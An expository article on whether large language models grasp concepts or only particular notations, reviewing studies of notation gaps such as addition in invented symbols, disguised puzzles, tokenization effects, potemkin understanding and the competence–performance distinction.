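# Whether Language Models Understand a Concept or Only One Notation for It

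## What it means to give the same problem in another notation

Researchers test large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, by setting them problems and counting the right answers. The count depends partly on how the problems are written. A model may solve an equation but fail the same problem written as a story, or add correctly in ordinary digits but make mistakes when the digits come from another script. Researchers disagree about what such a failure shows. The model may never have learned the concept, only how to handle one notation for it, or it may have the concept but have trouble with the other notation.

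### One problem in five forms

A man rides a bus out of town at 20 miles an hour and walks back along the same road at 3 miles an hour. The whole trip takes six hours. How far did he go? Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave five models a set of problems in several forms in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*. This problem is lightly reworded from that set.

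As an equation the problem is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, where x is the distance one way in miles: every mile costs a twentieth of an hour on the bus and a third of an hour on foot. A sentence version puts the equation into words and drops the man and the bus. Multiply a certain number by the sum of one twentieth and one third, and the result is 6; what is the number? A table can give the two speeds as distance against time, with a note that the man goes out by bus, walks back the same way and is gone for six hours:

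| Hours | Miles by bus | Miles on foot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 |

And a programmer could write a short function in the language Python and ask which x makes it return 6:

```python
def hours_away(x):
    return x / 20 + x / 3
```

Adding the fractions gives 1/20 + 1/3 = 23/60, so x = 6 × 60/23 = 360/23, or about 15.7 miles each way. The ride takes about 47 minutes and the walk takes the remaining five hours and 13 minutes.

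The five statements are not quite interchangeable. "How far did he go" can mean how far from town he got, which is 360/23 miles, or how much ground he covered, which is 720/23, about 31.3 miles. The equation and the function don't have this ambiguity. A grader with 360/23 on the answer key would mark down a model that correctly worked out the round trip. Dudeney (1932) avoids the ambiguity in an older puzzle of the same type, *The Omnibus Ride*, by using the verb "ride". A couple take a bus at nine miles an hour and walk home at three, and the question is how far they can ride if they are to be back in eight hours. The answer can only be the one-way distance, 18 miles. The table also leaves something out, because it stops at three hours and the man walks for more than five, so the reader has to assume that he keeps the same pace.

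Answers can also be written in different notations, which can complicate grading. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five models on word problems with quantities written as decimals, fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or converted units. Scores fell sharply under a strict automatic grader, mostly because it could not parse scientific notation containing a multiplication sign. But the models also made real mistakes. Mistral Small 4 got only about 70 percent of the unit-converted problems right, and it made 265 errors that were off by an exact power of ten.

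A notation is a system of signs for stating a problem, such as prose, equations, tables, graphs, program code or a formal logic. Equivalent forms are statements of one problem that give the same information and have the same answer. The bus story is not equivalent to the equation until someone adds "each way" to the question. A story with new numbers is not an equivalent form either. A variant that Nath and colleagues also used, with speeds of 10 and 2 miles an hour and a five-hour trip, has the same structure, but its answer is 25/3. A notation gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between two equivalent forms of the same set of problems.

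"Concept" is harder to define. In the bus problem, it is roughly that travel time is distance divided by speed, and that the times for the two legs add up. Having the concept means being able to use it where it applies, but there is disagreement about how many situations that should include. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*. They define a true grasp as maintaining performance, and respecting the mathematical properties of the operation, even under novel conditions. By that definition, a large notation gap proves that the grasp is missing, but anyone who doubts the definition will first want to know what the unfamiliar form required besides the concept.

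### The same information, different work

The psychologists Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a solver can infer the same things from each. Two such representations are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A list of coordinates and a graph of the same points hold the same information, but a peak or a break in the curve is obvious on the graph and takes some work to find in the list.

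Larkin and Simon say explicitly that "easily and quickly" depends on who is solving. They define a representation as the data together with the operations a solver can perform on it. The Python function is convenient for someone with a computer, who can try values of x until the result is close to 6. For someone with only a pencil, it is no easier to use than the equation. Intuition is a poor guide to which form will suit which solver. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, found that beginning algebra students did better on simple story problems than on the equivalent equations, contrary to what teachers and education researchers believed.

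Larkin and Simon divide problem solving into searching for the relevant items, recognizing them, and drawing inferences. They expected the form in which a problem is given to matter a great deal for search and recognition and much less for inference. Their best example is a person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones. That person will have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. The reader fails to retrieve relevant knowledge from memory because the text does not match the form in which they stored it.

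That example gives something to both sides of the later argument. The reader plainly knows Russian, so a gap between two informationally equivalent forms cannot by itself show that a solver lacks the knowledge. But Larkin and Simon model knowledge as a stock of rules, each of which fires when it meets a particular pattern, and they add that training can remove the difficulty only by building whole new sets of rules for the new form. If that is how a solver works, it has one skill per notation, and it becomes fair to ask what the single concept behind them is supposed to be. There is also a way around the problem, which Larkin and Simon mention and then set aside for the sake of their analysis: a solver can translate a bad form into a better one and work there. (The idea has its roots in cognitive psychology, as *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) recounts, and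 more exactly in a debate of the 1970s over whether the mind holds image-like representations. The computer supplied the comparison: the same data can be encoded in it in several ways that suit different kinds of processing.)

### Four kinds of change

Every form of the bus problem requires a reading step, working out what the statement says, and a computing step, carrying out the calculation or inference. Experiments that "change the notation" differ a good deal in how they affect each step.

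Some tests move a problem between familiar notations, such as from the story to the equation. The model has seen both kinds of notation many times, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for failure. If it solves the equation but not the story, it can evidently do the arithmetic, and the likely problem is the step of turning a bus ride and a walk into two fractions. That step requires the concept of speed. Solving the equation doesn't, so a model that solves only the equation has shown only that it can work with fractions. A failure between familiar notations therefore bears directly on whether the model understands the concept, provided the two forms are equivalent and someone has checked which of them requires it.

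Logically equivalent rewriting stays within one notation. The rule "if an animal is a dog, then it is a mammal" can become "if something is not a mammal, then it is not a dog". In an example from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), the model learns that an animal is a mammal and has to decide whether it must be a dog. The answer is no under either wording. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, do this systematically with three standard laws of logic:

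- material implication turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B";
- double negation turns "A" into "not not A";
- De Morgan's laws turn "not both A and B" into "not A, or not B".

Researchers use laws of logical equivalence to rewrite a puzzle's rules in formal logic, leave the facts and the question unchanged, and translate the rewritten rules back into English. Failure on the new version is stronger evidence that a model doesn't understand the concept itself, since recognizing that these sentences are equivalent is a large part of understanding "if", "not" and "or". But the model may also fail because the rewritten sentences are longer and more tangled, which creates more chances for error. English "if" also doesn't always mean what it means in formal logic, so the translated rules may not be exactly equivalent to the originals.

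Other changes scramble the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible transformations to problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. One reverses the letters of each word, so the bus story would begin "A nam sedir a sub". Others write the text back and forth across a grid, or interleave it word by word with a second problem. The prompt gives the decoding rule in plain English and tells the model to restore the text before solving the problem. A person could do the decoding with pencil and paper, though it would be tedious. A model may answer wrongly only because it failed to restore the text, so a wrong answer reveals little about its mathematical ability unless the experimenter also checks whether it recovered the original. The kinds of change overlap somewhat, since one of the 13 transformations inserts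 "not not" before adjectives and numbers, which is double negation again.

A model given invented symbols has to learn the notation on the spot. Yan and colleagues replace the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, so that 7 might become Y, and pose addition problems in the new symbols. In *Semantic Deception*, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) supply a dictionary in the prompt and sometimes choose words whose ordinary meanings are misleading. In one item, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, and the sum 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, so a model that replies "Paris" has failed. Such a failure may reflect trouble with looking up symbols or suppressing the words' usual meanings as much as trouble with addition. Success is more informative than failure here, because the model has no memorized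 sums in the new symbols. But a model can succeed by translating everything back into ordinary digits and adding those, so success doesn't show whether it can add in any other way.

Some real notations are rare, so they fall between the familiar and the invented. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 numeral scripts besides the usual one. By their count, ordinary digits make up about 72 percent of the digits in training text, Devanagari digits about 9 percent and Thai digits 0.4 percent, while Javanese digits hardly occur. Of the changes they made to the prompt, adding a table that matched the unfamiliar digits to the ordinary ones helped most, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty was in reading the digits.

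### What a model receives and how it learned

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most tokenizers start from characters or bytes and merge the combinations that appear most often in a large sample of text. This suits prose, where a common word becomes one token, but it suits numerals less well because, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out, a numeral's meaning depends on its digits and their places, not on how often they appear together. Developers have dealt with this in different ways. Reddy and colleagues show that GPT-4o divides 922,436.38 into five tokens (922, the comma, 436, the point, 38), while Gemini 2.5 Pro divides it into ten, one for each character.

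Tokenization also affects the output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. Up to the equals sign, Llama 3 receives four tokens and Qwen 2 receives eight. Llama 3 must then produce all three digits of 578 correctly in a single step, whereas Qwen 2 can produce one digit at a time. When Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on such sums, how the answer was split into tokens determined how well the models learned, while how the question was split made little difference.

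Many spaces in program code are optional, but a tokenizer splits text according to how often strings occur, so an optional space can change the tokens. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of ".factorial", which one tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot doesn't change the program, but it changes the tokens to "." and " factorial". In the paper's example, that space turned a model's wrong translation of the program into a correct one. Any change of notation also changes the tokens, so a notation gap may begin with tokenization, before the model uses anything that could be called a concept.

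In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the model to make the correct tokens more likely. The model usually does well with whatever appears often in that text, so the share of Thai digits matters. The pretrained model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

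A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Users first obtained it with prompts such as "reason step-by-step". Later, according to De Leeuw and colleagues, models such as OpenAI's o1 learned, partly through reinforcement learning, to write one before every answer. When a problem is in an awkward notation, the model can use the chain of thought to rewrite it, as Larkin and Simon's solver does with a bad form. After reading about the bus, for example, it can write down x/20 + x/3 = 6 and work from the equation. A model that must answer at once has to interpret the problem and compute the answer without writing any intermediate steps.

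A notation gap has three main interpretations. The first is that the model has only separate skills, each tied to the notation in which it learned the task, and no underlying concept. The second is that the model has one concept that applies to every notation but can't access it from some of them. The third is that understanding comes in degrees, and a model understands a concept better the wider the range of forms in which it can use it.

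## The view that competence is tied to the notation

The strongest interpretation of a notation gap is that the model has no concept behind its correct answers. On this view, it has seen how sums in ordinary digits usually come out and how questions about buses and walks usually go, and it repeats those patterns. Yan and colleagues write that current models do elementary addition "via pattern matching, not robust rule induction". Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, write that models "parse questions without deep understanding". De Leeuw and colleagues go further and deny that models have any "genuine reasoning capacities".

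### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who grasps a concept can apply it however a problem is written.
2. Language models that solve a problem in one form often fail it in an equivalent form.
3. So the models do not grasp the concept, and their correct answers come from patterns particular to the form they solved.

Step 2 is an empirical question. The relevant evidence includes tests on addition in invented symbols, disguised puzzles, rearranged tables, rewritten logic rules and restated geometry problems, as well as cases where training in one notation fails to help in another.

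The argument depends mainly on step 1, which is false of people if taken literally, as Larkin and Simon's reader of Russian shows. A defender has to add the condition that whoever grasps a concept can apply it in any notation they can read. Yan and colleagues build something like this into their test by giving the model the rules for the new symbols, which makes unfamiliarity a weaker explanation for failure. But the condition also makes step 2 harder to establish, because an experimenter now has to show that the two forms are equivalent and that the model could read both.

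Step 3 is also a stronger conclusion than the other two steps support. They show at most that the model's grasp of addition isn't fully general. The model might still have learned a proper rule for addition, including carrying, that works only on the digits 0 to 9. The word "patterns" suggests looser habits that give the right answer on common inputs, and evidence for those has to come from the notation in which the model does well.

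### Origins in 2023

Most of these experiments have forerunners from 2023, when models were much weaker. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 is 63, where base 10 gives 62. A model that understands why columns carry should get 63, while one that has only absorbed many base-10 sums will tend to give 62. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common and bases 9 and 11 are rare, so the design also shows whether familiarity matters. Models also had to give the next number in each base, as a check that they understood the base at all. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses much the same design, with base 10 as the ordinary case. The two versions of a sum have different answers, so they are not equivalent forms. They test whether the model has a general rule for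 place value.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the correct answer is a likely string of words, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. It also predicted a weaker effect for the likelihood of the question. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1 and found it much less sensitive to how common a task was, though neither effect had gone away. The rarity of a task still mattered when the task was hard, and it affected the number of tokens o1 used.

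This gives a mechanism for step 3, because a problem in a rare notation is also an improbable piece of text. But it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. A model that could only recite would decode almost no unlikely word sequences, whereas GPT-4 decoded 13 percent of them, so it seems to have the ability but to apply it unreliably.

### Addition in invented symbols

Yan and colleagues wrote 100,000 additions with numbers of up to 20 digits and replaced the digits with symbols in some of them, using ten different mappings. In the prompt they print, the symbols u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9 in that order, but the prompt doesn't include this mapping. It contains a table of all 55 sums of two symbols (v + v = du, for example, which is 5 + 5 = 10), instructions for lining up the numbers and carrying, and two worked examples, one of which is dcce + dae = adaa, or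 1996 + 126 = 2122.

| Model | Correct in digits (%) | Correct in symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |

Claude and Gemini are the only models that start above 99 percent accuracy, but their final scores differ widely. The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 7.5 percent or less in symbols, but several models score higher than that, Gemini by a wide margin.

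The two columns also differ in their prompts. With ordinary digits, the prompt gives the sum and asks the model to think step by step. The symbol prompt adds rules and a prescribed layout, and Yan and colleagues found that rules and worked examples can hurt performance even with ordinary digits. Under one such prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's score for carrying correctly fell from 74 to 38 percent. With symbols it was 0.13 percent, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the comparison can't show how much of it comes from the notation.

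Accuracy also falls as the sums get longer. In one appendix experiment, the same Qwen model solved 55 percent of symbol sums with one to three digits, 24 percent with four to six, 9 percent with seven to nine, and 0.4 percent with eighteen to twenty. A solver that followed a single procedure and got each column right about three times in four would score about 55, 23, 9 and 0.4 percent, taking the middle of each range. Such a solver would have a rule but apply it unreliably, which is different from having no rule. However, in another table in the paper, the same model scored 29 percent on the shortest sums and almost zero on everything longer, so the fit may be a coincidence.

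Yan and colleagues looked for signs of pattern matching in ordinary digits by testing commutativity, the rule that A + B equals B + A. They took 50,000 pairs of numbers, asked for the sum in both orders, and repeated each question ten times. A pair counted as a violation if the model got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten runs or, by a stricter count, in all ten. Llama 3.1 8B had 13,324 violations by the looser count when it always chose its most likely next token. But this model gets fewer than half of its sums right, so it will often get only one of the two orders right by luck. When it chose tokens with some randomness, only six pairs were violations by the stricter count. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 strict violations under the same random sampling, about 3.5 percent of all pairs. This result is harder to dismiss, because luck is a poor explanation for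 a difference that holds in all ten runs.

Yan and colleagues also report that accuracy in many models drops for numbers of four to six digits and recovers for eight to ten, which a single procedure should not produce. The pattern is milder in their length-by-length figures for Qwen2.5 7B, where accuracy declines steadily to 79 percent at nine digits and then levels off up to thirteen.

De Leeuw and colleagues used short sums, with numbers of three to five digits, and varied how much the symbols meant. At the lowest level, the symbols were strings of letters such as "rcxxy". At the next level they were unrelated words, and at higher levels the words together formed a statement, then a request for a long answer, then a question with a one-word answer. Each model answered five sums ten times each per level, for 50 answers per level.

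| What the symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A one-word question | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

(GPT-4o and r1 have identical figures in four of the five rows. That could be chance, but it is odd enough to make one want to see the raw answers.)

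Few of the errors were of the "Paris" kind. Only o1 and r1, the two models with a built-in chain of thought, ever answered the sentence, in 6 and 10 percent of the one-word questions respectively. GPT-4o attempted the addition every time and still got 60 percent of those sums wrong, so the meaning of the words interfered even when the model had identified the task. In a single informal trial, the later model o3 also tried to add, but gave 9496 as the sum of 34825 and 6071. De Leeuw and colleagues concede that a phrase like "answer in one word" may test something other than the handling of symbols, because it is also an instruction.

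The most surprising result is in the top row of the table. GPT-4o got 94 percent of sums right when the digits were meaningless strings, against less than 10 percent in Yan and colleagues' experiment. De Leeuw and colleagues gave it a dictionary from digits to symbols, used shorter numbers, and accepted the answer in either notation, so the model could translate the problem into ordinary digits, add them and stop there. GPT-4o can evidently still add when a problem isn't written in familiar digits. Someone who holds the view can answer that if the model must first convert everything to ordinary digits, its competence is tied to them. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than that the model only matches patterns.

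### Disguised puzzles

Borah and colleagues observe that models handle arithmetic, truth tables and syllogisms well in standard form. Their benchmark has 1,108 questions of four other kinds: first-order logic, family relations, number series and directions. It disguises questions in different ways. For example, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes 6 km north, 4 east, 6 south, 3 east, 4 west and 5 north. In the number series, a planet name or a 32-character code replaces each digit. GPT-5 solved one of the planet puzzles, reading "Jupiter Mercury Saturn" as 516 and finding the missing term, 524.

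With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 did worse across the benchmark, falling from 98 to 56 percent on logic, from 77 to 60 on number series, from 64 to 44 on directions, and from 52 to 45 on the most heavily disguised family puzzles. Borah and colleagues' headline figures are average drops of 47 percent for GPT-4o, 27 for GPT-5 and 22 for o4-mini. These drops are relative to the original score, so a fall from 64 to 44 counts as 31 percent. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99 percent on both versions.

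This would be some of the best evidence for the view if the versions were equivalent. Some are not. Borah and colleagues print four of GPT-5's failures with its reasoning, and in three of them the rewriting changed the problem:

- A logic puzzle has the premise that any game selling more than a million copies gets onto the Top 10 list. The disguised version makes such sales a necessity for being on the list. GPT-5 replied that they were therefore not sufficient, and Borah and colleagues recorded this as the model reversing the implication.
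- A boy is "the son of only son of my grandfather", which makes him the speaker's brother. In the disguised version he is the son of the only son of "my great-grandfather's only grandson", one generation further down. GPT-5 answered "son", which fits the new wording, but the answer key still had "brother".
- Two men set off in opposite directions and take turns at each kilometre. The disguised version leaves out "opposite directions", and GPT-5 assumed that they set off the same way.

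The fourth failure is real. GPT-5 calculated that the missing term in a series was 31, but then continued past the end of the series and answered 141.

Two annotators had approved these rewrites with high agreement, and a theorem prover was supposed to have confirmed the logic ones. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 1,108 questions have the same fault, but Borah and colleagues picked these four to illustrate the model's errors. An unknown part of the fall from 98 to 56 may come from mistakes in the answer key. Even the sound rewrites often add steps, as the walk does, so they test the computing step as well as the reading step.

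Borah and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of memorization by running a statistical test on the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, meant to detect whether a text was in its training data. The test flagged the disguised questions more strongly than the originals, which they took as a sign that the model relies on memory when a problem looks strange. But they had written the disguised versions themselves, while many of the originals came from public puzzle sites. Llama is very unlikely to have memorized the new versions but not the old ones, so something else in the wording probably caused the result.

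### Tables rewritten as sentences

Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, kept a table's data and the questions about it fixed but changed the layout. GPT-4o picked columns that would fit naturally into prose, and a template turned their values into sentences. For example, a student's grade and standing would move from two cells into one line of text.

Zhang and colleagues compared models that read the table directly with systems that write and run a database query in SQL. The direct readers' scores fell only slightly after the change: GPT-4o fell from 45.4 to 41.9 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.1 to 50.8, and Qwen3 235B from 38.2 to 36.7. The query writers' scores fell from 69.1 to 38.7 percent in one case and from 69.6 to 24.1 in the other. On web tables with poor column headings, the sentences often improved the direct readers' scores because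 they spelled out what the values meant.

The systems that write SQL queries are a clear case of competence tied to a format, because a query can only select a column that exists. XiYan, the worse affected of the two, ran on GPT-4o, which lost 3.4 points when it read the tables directly and 45.5 when it had to go through SQL. The size of a notation gap therefore depends on how the system has to produce its answer as well as on the model. The small gaps among models that read the tables directly count against the view, though less strongly than they might. These models were wrong about half the time in either layout, and similar averages can hide many flips, which are problems where the answer changes between right and wrong when the form changes.

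### Potemkin understanding

The most careful defence of the view concerns what a test can prove. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which is why a few exam questions are enough to show that a person understands it. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions will expose the mistake.

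Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string valid or invalid, and they call the correct one f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that f* is the only interpretation in F_h that answers all of them correctly. If F_l equals F_h or lies inside it, passing the keystone shows that a model holds f*, just as it does for a person. If models can misunderstand in ways that no person does, a model can pass the keystone with the wrong f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

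The argument fixes a weakness in step 1 by replacing the claim that understanding always shows in every form with the weaker claim that success in one form is good evidence of understanding in people, for reasons that may not hold for models. It also applies beyond notation, since defining a haiku and writing one are different tasks, not two forms of the same problem.

To see whether models do this, Mancoridis and colleagues used the ability to define a concept as the keystone. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether an example fits, producing an example under constraints, and editing an example so that it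 does or doesn't fit. The failure rates were 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40, respectively. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a line that didn't rhyme.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected to the scoring on several grounds. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task so that guessing would score 1. The raw error rate is about 28 percent. The post also halves the other two columns, but the paper describes doubling only the first, so 40 percent appears to be the correct figure for those two. The items on psychological bias include 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled them, but whether a stranger's complaint shows a particular bias is often debatable, so some of the models' errors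 may be disagreements with the experts.

A more damaging objection is that there is no human baseline. The argument depends on F_h, which Mancoridis and colleagues never measured. They have "faith" that a person who can define a haiku understands haikus. The post replies that students often memorize definitions they can't use. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the gap between defining a concept and using it proves less. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by trying a stricter keystone, a correct definition plus several correct judgements, and found that models that met it were only slightly more reliable on further questions.

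Their incoherence test doesn't rely on comparing models with people. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, has to say which it is. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly as often, and the reasoning model o3-mini under 2 percent of the time. A model that contradicts itself about a third of the time can't be working from one stable idea of the concept, even a mistaken one. But the models differ so widely that incoherence can't be a general property of language models.

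*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a follow-up on recent models, adds to the case but also shows its limits. It used puzzles from the ARC benchmark, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. It also tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models could use each rule in five further ways: writing it as a program, recognizing valid examples, making a new one, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from output to input. The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the 400 original puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent.

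Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a solver that passes each of five unrelated tests nine times in ten will pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues checked this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in every way. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2 percent when given the same test five times. Without the test of making a new example, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent. On those puzzles, at least, GPT-5.4 failed mostly because it did the same task unreliably, and hardly at all because it could use a rule in one way but not in another.

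Beger and colleagues regard a different result as direct evidence of potemkins. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but answered another test wrongly, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21.1 percent of the time. Low agreement is nearly guaranteed here, because a correct program will disagree with a wrong answer. The matches presumably come from programs that passed the checks without being fully correct, and from puzzles that allow more than one rule.

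## The view that the concept is there and the notation gets in the way

A student can fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Cognitive scientists therefore separate competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms for language models without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. If a model has a concept but some notations prevent the model from using it, the notation gap is a gap in performance only.

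The bus problem shows how this could happen. A model that treats the six hours as the time spent on the bus will answer 120 miles, having multiplied speed by time correctly but misread a condition. Another model may write x/20 + x/3 = 6 and then add the fractions wrongly. Neither mistake, one in reading and the other in computing, shows that the model misunderstands speed.

A model may fail a test even when it has the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always means the competence is missing. One possible cause of failure is that the test also requires some other ability. For example, a model may have trouble saying which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities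 of smaller language models*, found that heavier demands lowered scores on four kinds of task, especially in models with fewer parameters and less training data. A model may also be unable to do enough computation, as when it must answer without a chain of thought. Or one mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition can form a general procedure and still make mistakes, because answers they memorized earlier interfere with it until further training removes them.

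Given the distinction between competence and performance, a model that fails a test may still have the relevant competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy doesn't establish competence either, unless the experimenter has ruled out shallow shortcuts.

### What would refute it

A defender of a model can blame any failure on the notation, so the view is testable only if it predicts which kinds of help will remove the errors. If the notation is the obstacle, a model should answer correctly when someone translates the problem into a familiar notation, rewords an awkward sentence or supplies a calculator.

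The help must not include the concept itself. Rewriting the bus story as x/20 + x/3 = 6 shows how speed, distance and time are related, whereas changing Thai digits into ordinary ones does not. Millière and Rathkopf similarly count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under test.

Proponents of this view apply it to a dispute over letter puzzles, in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Models did as well as people until researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. If the defenders are right, a model with such a tool should solve the puzzles.

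Some results would count heavily against the view. A model might restate a problem correctly, and do the calculation correctly when given it on its own, yet fail to get from the restated problem to the calculation. Or its errors might disappear only when the helper has already applied the concept.

### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can turn a word problem into an expression and whether they can calculate the answer. It used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps, such as finding how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. The study gave models the whole problem, the bare calculation, or the story with instructions to write an expression without calculating it. Another version replaced the numbers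 in the story with letters. The table shows how much a chain of thought helped with each task, averaged over Llama 3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | Correct answer | Gain from a chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 10 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Expression with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 32B wrote the correct algebraic expression for 76.8 percent of the problems. It can't have reached the correct final answer on more than about 40 percent, because adding a chain of thought raised that score by 59.7 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that poor final answers often come from weak arithmetic after a model has set the problem up correctly.

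The comparison favours setting up, however, because a model writes an expression one token at a time and can do some work at each token, whereas it has to produce a number like 10 more or less at once. On SVAMP, a set of problems with a single operation, the result often reversed, and even the smallest models were better at calculating than at writing the expression. Llama 3 8B set up only 45.7 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly using letters, and 56.7 percent with a chain of thought, so a large part of its difficulty was in the half of the task that requires the concept.

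Cheng and colleagues also looked for the set-up inside the model, using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They ran Llama 3 8B on a story whose answer was x − y, then copied values from a middle layer into its run on a story whose answer was 5 + 3. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 2. The copied subtraction worked on numbers that weren't in the first story, which is hard to explain if the model has separate methods for letters and digits. But both stories were short English prose, so the result doesn't show that the same subtraction would work on a problem written as a table or a program.

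Two steps may be too few to describe how a model solves a word problem. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, find four stages inside a model: recognizing the type of situation, planning the operations, matching numbers to them, and computing. When an irrelevant clause in the problem leads to a wrong answer, they trace the error to the planning stage. This is a difficulty for the view, because choosing an operation, such as dividing distance by speed, is a large part of what the concept is for. An irrelevant clause can evidently disrupt the use of the concept as well as the reading that comes before it.

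Errors in written reasoning give the view more support. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them into classes and finds that errors in understanding the problem, in logic and in arithmetic are common, while errors in knowledge of mathematical concepts are infrequent. In about 6.3 percent of cases, the model reached the right conclusion and then copied it wrongly into its final answer, which is a clear failure of performance. The low count of conceptual errors depends partly on the classification, though. Misinterpreting a condition is classed as an error in "problem understanding", and the two sides disagree about whether such errors are conceptual.

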